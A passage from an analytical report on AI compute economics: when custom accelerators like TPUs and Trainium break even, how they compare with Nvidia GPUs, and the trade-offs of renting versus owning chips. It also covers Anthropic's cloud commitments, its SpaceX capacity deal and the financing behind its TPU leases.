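saving per chip = q × GPU price − custom chip price

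with both prices including networking. Differences in electricity and building costs can be added over the chip's life, but they are small here.

A chip programme that costs $2 billion and saves $15,000 per chip breaks even at about 133,000 chips. The $2 billion is only an illustration, since companies seldom publish what a chip programme costs. The $15,000 saving is realistic for a strong chip. In the worked example, where q is 0.92, each Ironwood replaces about $50,000 of GPU hardware and saves about $18,500. That example uses the price an outside customer pays for Ironwood, so the designer would save more.

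The result is very sensitive to performance and to the GPU seller's prices:

| Case, with a fixed cost of $2 billion | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $15,000 | 133,000 |
| Worked example | $18,500 | 108,000 |
| GPU system becomes 20% cheaper | $8,700 | 230,000 |
| Custom chip does 60% of a GPU's useful work | $1,250 | 1,600,000 |

A chip that costs the same to make as the one in the worked example, but does 60% as much useful work as the GPU, needs about 15 times the production volume. A company can't be sure which it has until engineers have run real models on the finished chip.

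Amazon is well past the break-even point on these assumptions. At an H100 price of $20,000, each Trainium2 replaces about $13,200 worth of GPU and saves $9,200, so a $2 billion programme would need about 217,000 chips to break even. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. This comparison excludes networking costs and assumes Trainium2 reaches the same utilisation as the H100.

A small developer could not recover a fixed cost of $2 billion. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, which would pay for about 22,000 GB200s at the cost in the worked example. The fixed cost would be about $91,000 per chip if spread over 22,000 chips, which is more than the GPUs would cost, compared with $2,000 per chip over a million chips. Each new generation also incurs the fixed cost again, and Google introduced four new TPU systems in 2026. Designing a competitive accelerator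 is therefore feasible only for companies that spend several billion dollars on hardware per generation and expect to keep doing so.

### The programmes in late 2026

Google and Amazon have the only custom accelerators in this group with a clear record of training frontier models.

| Programme | Main work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Trains and serves Gemini and Claude | Eighth generation; nearly 100 customers |
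| Amazon Trainium | Trains and serves Claude | Third generation; sales outside Amazon's cloud planned for late 2027 |
| Microsoft Maia | Mainly serves models | Maia 200, after long delays |
| Meta MTIA | Mainly runs recommendation systems | Much smaller volumes than TPU or Trainium |
| OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeno | Mainly intended to serve models | First deployment planned for the second half of 2026 |

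Google trained Gemini 3 and every earlier Gemini model entirely on TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. In November 2026 Google added two variants to its eighth TPU generation. The 8tx protects data while processing it, for customers in regulated industries, and the 8i Max has twice the computing speed and memory bandwidth of the 8i. Google had published neither prices nor launch dates, according to *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026).

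Trainium's track record comes mostly from Anthropic's use of it. In late 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Anthropic was training its Claude 4 generation on a cluster of 500,000 Trainium2 chips (The Next Platform, *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, 2025). Trainium3 went on general release that December, and Amazon is designing Trainium4 to be at least three times as fast as Trainium3 with 8-bit numbers. Amazon says its own chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (鲍奕龙, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). That figure includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, so it doesn't show how much Trainium saved.

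Microsoft's programme has gone less well. Patel and colleagues described it as struggling in late 2025, and *Anthropic's Multi-Accelerator Strategy Cuts AI Costs 30-60% vs Nvidia* (2026), an article on a hardware news site, reported that Maia 200 was delayed by more than two years. Microsoft built the chip for inference and still depends heavily on Nvidia for the GPUs it rents to customers, so it earns a thinner margin on them than Google can earn on TPUs.

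Meta's MTIA chips grew out of the systems that rank posts and advertisements for its users. Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024, but Epoch AI judges that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer custom chips than Google or Amazon. For larger models, Meta has turned to other companies' hardware, and TPUs now run in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

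OpenAI's Jalapeno chip came too late to have trained the models the company released before the second half of 2026. Bernstein's October estimate suggests a modest saving. The cost of a one-gigawatt site varied by $4.9 billion between the cheapest chip and the most expensive, or about 12% of the top figure. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that a gigawatt of Jalapeno does as much useful work as a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems. If it did, OpenAI would recover the cost of an illustrative $2 billion chip programme in less than half a gigawatt.

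### What independent comparisons found

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that an hour on an Ironwood chip cost Google 44% less than an hour on a GB200. For a large customer renting from Google, they estimated savings of up to 30% against the GB200 and 41% against the GB300, a later version with more memory. They put Anthropic's rent at $1.60 per chip-hour.

They also estimated that Anthropic would pay 52% less for useful training computation on TPUs than on GB300s, assuming 40% utilisation on the TPUs and 30% on the GPUs. They justified the gap by arguing that Anthropic has experienced engineers, some of them from Google, and that Nvidia advertises peak speeds its chips can't sustain. Even in tests that favour high speed, Nvidia's H100 generation reached about 80% of its peak, and the next generation reached 70% to 80%. If both chips run at 30% utilisation, the saving in their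 model falls to 37%. By their figures, Anthropic would break even with TPUs at 19% utilisation and GPUs still at 30%, so the TPU's advantage doesn't depend on exceptional engineering.

SemiAnalysis has since lowered its hourly estimates for Nvidia's systems. Its 2025 percentages imply about $2.30 for the GB200 and $2.70 for the GB300, but its July 2026 figures are $1.86 and $2.31. If Anthropic still paid $1.60 an hour for an Ironwood, it would save 14% compared with the GB200 and 31% compared with the GB300. Google's prices may have fallen too, and the two sets of figures may assume different kinds of buyer.

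Measurements of real workloads are rarer than cost models. Ibarra and colleagues published tests in September 2026 in which Ironwood and two Nvidia GPUs served Qwen3.5, an openly available model, with 8-bit numbers. The costs assume that a large laboratory buys the TPUs:

| Cost per million tokens | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
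| Typical complete answer in 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

In the headline result, with many users at once, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200, but users waited 5.4 seconds for the first word, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200. At some response times the B200 was cheaper. Nvidia also led when its GPUs used 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't process directly, but using them lowers the quality of the answers.

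A full GB300 rack had about a 30% advantage at medium response times when separate groups of GPUs processed the prompts and generated the answers. Google uses that method internally but had not finished a version for outside customers. The tests covered inference on one model, after Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software. They are good evidence that TPUs can compete on price outside Google, but weaker evidence of how much a typical customer would save.

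### Nvidia's reply

In November 2025, Nvidia responded to the attention around TPUs by publicly stating that it was a generation ahead. It argued that its GPUs run every AI model and are more versatile than chips designed for particular tasks. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the same month that Nvidia's software keeps old GPUs useful for longer, and that customers were still fully using A100s shipped six years earlier.

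Flexibility matters because developers change their models more often than they replace their chips. An owner of GPUs can move them from training to inference, use them for a new model design or rent them to another company. A chip designer has to guess years in advance which calculations will matter, and a wrong guess can leave the chip poorly suited to some models, as the TPU is to those with narrow attention heads.

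Mature software can also matter more than hardware price. SemiAnalysis found that three software techniques together raised a B300 GPU's output from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second. Wccftech reported that, in Morgan Stanley's model, a data centre with GB200s had a profit margin of about 78% and one with AMD's MI355X had a margin of minus 64%, at nearly the same yearly cost. A data centre using custom chips with poor software could also lose money.

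The cost formula can account for resale value by subtracting the expected sale price, discounted for the years until the sale, from P. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, which leaves about 19% after five years. If a GB200 system sold for that share of its purchase price and the TPU for nothing, the TPU's advantage in the worked example would shrink from 37% to 29%. The GB200 system would have to keep nearly two-thirds of its purchase price to close the gap.

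Resale value is therefore a reason to buy Nvidia GPUs, but not a decisive one. Creative Strategies, an analyst firm, still considers Nvidia highly competitive because customers pay for usable output and for confidence that a system will work on time. It considers custom chips more attractive for companies with large, stable workloads. Google and Amazon have such workloads, as do the biggest developers that rent from them.

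### Using custom chips without designing them

Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018 and began selling them for customers' own sites in 2026. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) lists frontier laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities among the buyers. In October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company other than Google to offer them (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The head of Google's cloud business claimed that its TPU sales were twice those of the nearest rival hyperscaler (ServerNews, 2026, *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*). Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its cloud from the end of 2027, a decision that *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links to manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

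These customers avoid the fixed cost of a design programme but pay the designer's margin. An Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour. SemiAnalysis's comparison of Google's costs with a customer's implies a cost of about $1.21 an hour for a large laboratory that buys the chip. A GB200 costs $1.86 an hour, so the buyer keeps about 78% of Google's saving. At Anthropic's estimated rent of $1.60 an hour, a tenant would keep about 31% but wouldn't have to finance the hardware.

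Selling custom accelerators to other companies lowers the break-even volume because the customer's only fixed cost is adapting its software. If that costs $2 million and a TPU saves 30 cents an hour, using about 760 chips for a year recovers the cost. A developer far too small to design its own accelerator can use that many. But it may not get the same discount as Anthropic, whose price Patel and colleagues think was at the low end of what Google charged.

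Google's TorchTPU software lets developers run PyTorch programs on its TPUs without first translating them into Google's own system. PyTorch is the usual tool for building models on GPUs, so this makes switching to TPUs easier. Ibarra and colleagues expected TorchTPU's public release in October 2026. Customers still have to write specialised code to get the best performance.

Outside developers that use Google's TPUs also depend on a supplier with its own uses for the chips. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google was still keeping most of its TPUs for itself. In 2025, Google could not install TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly because it was short of sites with power. Developers also need such sites to benefit from cheaper chips.

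### Bargaining with more than one supplier

A developer that can use only GPUs has to accept Nvidia's price or do without. In the worked example, a buyer that could move to TPUs at no cost and with equal utilisation would pay at most about $29,000 for a GB200 with networking, compared with the actual price of $54,000. Nvidia can charge more because switching takes time and Google can't supply everyone, so anything that makes switching easier lowers the price a buyer has to accept.

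OpenAI seems to have benefited from competition between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs before it used any TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimated that this competition had saved it about 30% on its Nvidia hardware. The saving came through Nvidia's investment in OpenAI rather than a lower list price, which would have reduced Nvidia's margin and alarmed its shareholders. The 30% probably overstates the benefit, because OpenAI gave up shares in return. The investment was a discount only to the extent that Nvidia paid more for the shares, or accepted weaker terms, than other investors would have.

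Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. In April 2026, it said that this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient (Anthropic, 2026). SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic uses TPUs mainly for training. Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner even as Anthropic signed a deal for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. About $400 billion of the compute commitments in Anthropic's prospectus are for TPUs.

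The arrangement gives Amazon, Google and Nvidia each a reason to offer Anthropic good terms, since Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere. But it also costs money, because engineers have to write and test performance-critical code for three kinds of hardware, and a job tuned for one can't move quickly to another. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute can easily justify hiring a few hundred extra engineers to cut that spending by 10%, but the same team would cost more than it saved for a developer that spends $50 million.

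Nvidia has some power to limit the alternatives to its GPUs. It has invested in several cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe, and Patel and colleagues argue that those companies have a strong incentive not to install competing chips. Using several designs gives a developer little protection from a shortage of manufacturing capacity, because TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

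## Renting, leasing and owning computing capacity

A developer can rent, lease or buy its chips. The choice affects how much cash it needs upfront and how soon it can use the chips. It also determines who loses money if the chips sit idle or newer ones outperform them.

### Five ways to obtain capacity

| Method | Who buys the chips | Who pays for idle chips | Who loses when chips become outdated | Usual wait |
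|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Minutes, if chips are free |
| Short contract, up to about a year | Cloud company | Customer, until the contract ends | Mostly the cloud company | Days to months |
| Multi-year cloud commitment | Cloud company | Customer, up to the agreed minimum | Depends on the terms | Short for existing capacity, a year or more for new sites |
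| Equipment lease in another company's building | Leasing company and its lenders | Customer | Customer during the lease, leasing company afterwards | Often a year or more |
| Ownership | Developer | Developer | Developer | About two years for a new gigawatt site |

On-demand rental is quick only for small orders. A cloud company loses money on every chip it leaves idle, so a frontier developer can't count on finding tens of thousands of available chips at short notice. Short contracts can supply far more if an owner has spare capacity. SpaceX signed short contracts of this kind with Anthropic in May 2026, with capacity ramping up in May and June, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

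The risk of paying for outdated chips under a multi-year commitment depends on its terms. A customer that committed to spend a certain sum may be able to spend some of that money on newer chips later, while one that reserved a particular cluster keeps paying for that cluster even after its chips are outdated.

An equipment lease covers the chips but not the building. The developer can choose its chips late, but it has to coordinate several contracts, because it can't use the leased chips until a building with power is ready for them.

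### When owning is cheaper than renting

An owner pays for a chip all year, while a customer renting by the hour pays only for the hours it uses. Owning is cheaper when

share of hours used > owner's hourly cost at full use ÷ hourly rental price

If owning a chip costs $1.80 an hour and renting one costs $3.00, owning breaks even when the chip is in use 60% of the time. An owner that uses the chip half the time pays $3.60 for each hour of use, which is more than the rent. At 90% use, the owner pays $2.00.

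The break-even also depends on how long the chip lasts. If hardware makes up nearly four-fifths of the yearly cost, as it did for the GB200 in the previous section, and the cost of capital is still 6.4%, a chip that lasts three years instead of five costs its owner about $2.60 an hour, and the break-even rises to 87%. For a chip that lasts five years, a drop in the rental price from $3.00 to $2.00 would raise the break-even to 90%.

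A developer with uneven demand can save money by owning some chips and renting others. Suppose it needs 100,000 chips all the time and another 50,000 for 40% of the hours. At the prices above, owning all of them costs $270,000 an hour, and renting all of them when needed costs an average of $360,000 an hour. Owning the first 100,000 and renting the rest when needed costs an average of $240,000 an hour.

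The rule doesn't apply to a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Both the tenant and the owner then pay for idle hours, so their hourly costs can be compared directly. By the estimates in the previous section, a large laboratory that bought Ironwood TPUs would pay about $1.21 an hour, compared with Anthropic's estimated rent of $1.60.

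Frontier developers rarely have idle chips. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A developer that keeps its chips busy would have lower running costs if it owned them, but buying requires more money upfront. A million Ironwood chips with their networking would cost about $31 billion to buy, while renting them for a year at $1.60 per chip-hour would cost $14 billion. Renting can also give a developer access to a site that already has power.

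### How rental prices moved in 2025 and 2026

Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 servers by 44% in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised prices by about 15%, to roughly $5 per GPU-hour, for short reservations of servers with the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Large developers negotiate their own rates, so these list prices are better evidence of which way prices moved than of what a frontier developer paid.

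The market still seemed tight in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term compute, according to its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This doesn't prove that prices had risen, because short contracts usually cost more anyway, since the owner has to find its next customer sooner. Google's behaviour is stronger evidence of a shortage. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity despite having a huge stock of its own chips, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

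A long contract protects a developer when prices rise, as Amazon's did in January 2026. But a developer that signed one just before the June 2025 price cut could have spent years paying more than new customers.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, equal to about 5% of its compute and infrastructure bill. Its suppliers bought nearly all the hardware. Anthropic generated $3.93 billion of cash from operations and had $3.45 billion of free cash flow after capital spending, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

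The amended prospectus of 2 November set out minimum spending with three cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spread each minimum evenly over its contract:

| Supplier | Minimum, $ billion | Period | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
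| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | 6.7 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract for which Microsoft has not delivered the capacity. Microsoft told investors in October that some GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Cancelling would save Anthropic money, but the company would still have to find the missing compute elsewhere.

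Anthropic also leases TPU systems through Broadcom. Parekh put these five-year leases at about $161 billion, with banks and investment funds paying for some of the chips. Anthropic rents from smaller cloud companies too, including Nscale and Lambda. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai in Akamai's filings, although Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

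### Why the published totals differ

Totals reported in September and October for Anthropic's commitments ranged from about $475 billion to $800 billion. Some journalists counted only cloud contracts, while others added chip leases or capacity without a fixed price.

*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the lowest total, which covers cloud contracts. It includes $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. This figure combines the minimums for the first three companies in the October prospectus with the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX agreements early, so even this total is more than it has to pay.

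Forlini added $417 billion of Anthropic's commitments to an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dated the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun at that date.

Tully's total of $630 billion covers seven agreements for infrastructure services and equipment leases.

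Kahn also gave a figure of up to $750 billion that includes chip leases. This may be the sum of the $475 billion of cloud contracts, the $125.2 billion of five-year lease payments reported by Forlini, and the top of the range for future TPU capacity. Replacing those lease payments with Parekh's $161 billion gives $786 billion, close to Parekh's own total of about $800 billion. Forlini's lease figure excludes interest, which may partly explain why it is lower than Parekh's. Neither Kahn nor Parekh is known to have added up the contracts in exactly this way.

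| Total, $ billion | Source of the figures | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | October prospectus | Cloud contracts, with SpaceX at its maximum |
| 542–567 | October prospectus | $417 billion of commitments and estimated future TPU capacity |
| 630 | October prospectus | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| 750–800 | October prospectus | Cloud contracts, chip leases and probably future TPU capacity |
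| 895.4 | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |

Anthropic was also signing new contracts while journalists were still adding up its existing ones. In September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) cited a Reuters report that put the contracts' total at $518 billion or more, including up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX. By late October, the SpaceX maximum had risen by $36 billion. The minimum for Google rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the prospectus and its first amendment.

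The later total of $900.9 billion is therefore the best figure for what Anthropic had signed by mid-November, but it isn't a complete forecast of spending. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic estimated that compute arrangements without fixed prices could cost another $150–175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

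Anthropic can't cancel most of these contracts at will. Tully described 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion, as non-cancellable. In the November amendment, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was for arrangements that had termination rights or still had to meet conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, was for arrangements with no termination rights or outstanding conditions.

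Very little of the flexible part falls due soon. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put the amount at $4.3 billion in the year to September 2027, out of total payments of about $70 billion.

### SpaceX as a supplier

SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic covered more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 in Memphis, and the companies then extended it to Colossus II, as Verdict reported. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced rate for the first two months, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

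By October the two companies had greatly expanded the arrangement. Anthropic's payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, which it expected in December. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized spending on all compute in the third quarter. The earliest notice dates are in January and March 2027, so the capacity could end by early April and the end of May.

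The notice period lets Anthropic drop expensive capacity if demand weakens or cheaper chips arrive. It also lets SpaceX take the chips back to use for its own models or rent to someone who pays more.

SpaceX could leave before Anthropic has enough capacity to replace what it loses. In Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filing, one table of longer-term commitments lists payments of $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. Payments are only a rough guide to when chips arrive, but these suggest that much of the replacement capacity will come after SpaceX's earliest possible exit. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so if SpaceX left early, Anthropic would probably have to divert chips from research or customers, or pay high prices for whatever was available.

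SpaceX also takes a large risk because it buys chips that last for years and rents them on contracts that customers can end within months. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google can also end its contract on 90 days' notice from 2027. At full delivery, the two would pay SpaceX about $4 billion a month.

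SpaceX has signed a further deal, worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, with another customer it didn't name, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). If Anthropic left, SpaceX's own researchers could train models faster on the freed chips, but SpaceX would lose the rent that helped pay for them.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic leases chips for dedicated sites through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. The first of these sites began operating in 2026, and the cloud company Fluidstack is one of the partners.

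The strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to chips, the larger expense, later. Tully puts GPUs and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. For a $40 billion site, a developer could first commit about $8 billion to buildings and power equipment, then choose the remaining $32 billion of hardware later. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the same money would buy about one and a half times as much computing power after a year.

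The leases still leave Anthropic with most of the risk of outdated chips for five years. Leading chips have typically stayed in frontier training for about four years, so Anthropic may need to move some leased chips to inference before their leases end.

Some of the power and building contracts last far longer than the five-year chip leases. Global Data Center Hub reported initial terms of 20 years, with yearly price increases and no limit on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on. If demand fell after the first chip lease, Anthropic could return the chips but would still owe money for the site and its power.

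Accounts differ on whether Anthropic buys any of the chips. Tully said it sometimes buys them, while Forlini and Global Data Center Hub described leases. Its low capital spending in the first half, $482 million, fits the leasing account better. That figure may not be typical of later years, because Anthropic expects capital spending, leases and other commitments to make up a growing share of its infrastructure investment.

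### The cost of buying late

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose by 77% in the third quarter of 2026, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue rose by 47%, to $17.0 billion. Compute therefore grew from 48% to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute costs rose to 58% of revenue last quarter, filing shows*). About half of the bill, $5.0 billion, was for short-term compute.

Anthropic has not published how much more it paid for this capacity than for long-term compute. With an assumed premium of 40%, the same compute would have cost $5.0 billion ÷ 1.4, or about $3.6 billion, under long contracts. The total bill would have been about $8.4 billion:

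| Assumed premium | Extra cost, $ billion | Compute as a share of revenue without it | Revenue per dollar of compute without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 53% | 1.88 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 50% | 2.01 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 47% | 2.12 |

If short contracts carried a 40% premium, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $0.9 billion on long contracts instead of a loss of $0.6 billion. If the $600 million of revenue lost to price cuts is also added back, revenue per dollar of compute rises to $2.08, the same as in the second quarter.

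This match depends on the assumed premium. It also assumes the second quarter had no expensive short-term compute, although SpaceX's capacity began arriving in May.

Dina, citing TechCrunch, linked the weaker margin to smaller cloud companies such as Nscale, but SpaceX could account for more of it. If Anthropic classified the SpaceX agreements as short-term, three months at the original price of $1.25 billion a month would come to $3.75 billion, or three-quarters of the short-term total.

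Buying compute late was still probably better than turning customers away. Anthropic's revenue rose by $1.1 billion more than its compute costs between the two quarters, although some of the new compute went to research. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that adjusted operating profit (which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges) rose slightly, even as the margin fell from 19% to 15%.

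A developer can use the same premium to decide how much capacity to reserve. If short-term compute costs 40% more than reserved compute and is always available, reserving another unit saves money on average when the chance of needing it is above about 71% (1 ÷ 1.4). The cheapest plan is to reserve enough to meet demand at about the 29th percentile of the forecast and buy any further capacity when it is needed.

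Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile, EconoTimes reported. If the company sized its long-term contracts to that scenario, it would expect to run short of computing capacity about nine times in ten.

That is more cautious than the calculation implies, but the calculation leaves out the worst outcomes. A company that reserves too much can face bills it can't pay for years, while one that reserves too little can lose customers to competitors if there is no short-term compute to buy. Amodei named both dangers. The premium Anthropic paid in the third quarter was partly the cost of avoiding the danger of reserving too much.

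### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

To meet its commitments, Anthropic depends on revenue that most of its customers have not promised to provide. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would be about $68 billion a year. Payments due in the first twelve months total $70.7 billion, and staff and other costs would take about another $18 billion in cash. Anthropic could cover the shortfall of about $21 billion from the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September.

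EconoTimes' figures imply that Anthropic's committed payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed flat, the yearly shortfall would grow to about $68 billion, and the remaining cash would run out in the first half of 2029. Anthropic could delay that by using its termination rights or raising money. The estimate also excludes the proceeds of its share sale in November.

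At the second quarter's $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, $117 billion of compute would support about $244 billion of revenue a year, 3.6 times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold over the previous year, so that level is possible, but the company expects its growth to slow.

Anthropic's minimum-spend contracts have so far covered only a small part of the gap. Contracted revenue still to come rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, or about two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Cash provides more protection, and together with $14.8 billion of undrawn credit it came to about $146.7 billion, just over twice the payments due within a year.

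Replacing short contracts with long ones would reduce costs but also make more of them fixed. If short-term compute costs 40% more than long-term compute, moving all of Anthropic's third-quarter short-term compute to long contracts would save about $5.7 billion a year. Anthropic would then owe about $14.3 billion a year for that capacity under contracts it couldn't easily leave. If customers used less, it could give the idle chips to researchers and keep training at the same pace or faster, as long as it could pay the rent.

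## How lenders, suppliers and shareholders finance the hardware

When a developer leases its chips, someone else has to pay for them on delivery. For Anthropic's largest TPU orders, that money comes mainly from banks, insurers and investment funds, which lend against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Broadcom and Google, which profit when more TPUs go into service, have promised to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Such a promise, called a backstop, lets a supplier make the loans cheaper without lending the money itself.

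### The $34.5 billion TPU financing

In June 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced a deal of about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing systems. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the lenders, called it "the largest private financing ever executed". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reconstructed how it works:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the TPU systems for five years.
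2. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion against that commitment.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.
4. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.

A special purpose vehicle is a company created for one transaction. This one holds only the racks, the lease and the debt, so lenders can see which payments and equipment back their loans, and Broadcom can limit what it might owe. The staged payments keep the debt roughly in line with the equipment that lenders could seize. Epoch AI expected the lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

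The debt has three classes:

| Class | Amount, $ billion | Yearly interest | Order of repayment after a loss | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Treasury bonds yield 4%, the average interest rate is about 6.0%. At that rate, repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes equal yearly payments of $8.2 billion, so Anthropic would pay less than a quarter of the hardware's price in the first year.

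### If Anthropic stops paying

If there is a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and the B investors get anything left over. If the proceeds don't cover what the A1 and A2 investors are owed, Broadcom pays the shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. That maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of debt Broadcom supports, perhaps because early rent will have repaid some of the debt before the last racks arrive.

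Suppose the vehicle borrows the full amount and repays a fifth of each class of debt every year, and Anthropic defaults after two years. The vehicle then owes $18.0 billion to the A1 and A2 investors and $2.7 billion to the B investors. If the racks have lost 28% of their value each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI hardware, they are worth $17.9 billion.

| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | B investors lose |
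|---|---|---|---|
| $20.7 billion (all the debt) | $18.0 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $17.9 billion (normal loss of value) | $17.9 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $8.9 billion (half of that) | $8.9 billion | $9.1 billion | $2.7 billion |

The lowest price may be the most realistic, because Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump, when few companies would want a gigawatt of used TPUs.

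### What the backstop is worth

Investors accept 5.75% on debt rated A2 but want 8.5% on debt rated B, a difference of 2.75 percentage points. On $24 billion, the lower rating would add $660 million a year in interest while the whole amount is outstanding. If the vehicle repaid the principal in five equal yearly instalments, the extra interest would total about $2.0 billion.

Epoch AI treats this 2.75-point gap as an upper bound on the backstop's value to investors, because A2 both has Broadcom's support and is repaid before B. In the middle row of the table above, the A1 and A2 investors would have lost less than 1% of their money without Broadcom's help, while the B investors lost everything. A2 would therefore have paid less than B even with no backstop. Every class that ranks ahead of B also has Broadcom's support, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each advantage.

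The bound applies only to the interest rate, and Broadcom's backstop may have had more effect on how much investors would lend. An extra $660 million would have raised Anthropic's yearly payment by about 8%, which it could have afforded. But the B class shows only that investors would lend $4.5 billion without a backstop. They might have refused to lend $34.5 billion on those terms at any reasonable rate.

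### Debt for the buildings

To house the TPUs, Anthropic's partner Fluidstack rents data centres from companies that borrow to build them. At each of five sites, a developer contributes the land, permits and grid connection. A project company borrows the construction money, owns the finished building and leases it to Fluidstack, which charges Anthropic for the space and for running it. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Fluidstack's ability to pay depends largely on Anthropic, so Google indirectly bears some of the risk of an Anthropic default.

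Epoch AI lists the power available for computing equipment at each site and the debt raised to build the site. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Project | Developer | Megawatts | Debt, $ billion | Debt per megawatt, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.200 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.733 | 8.4 |
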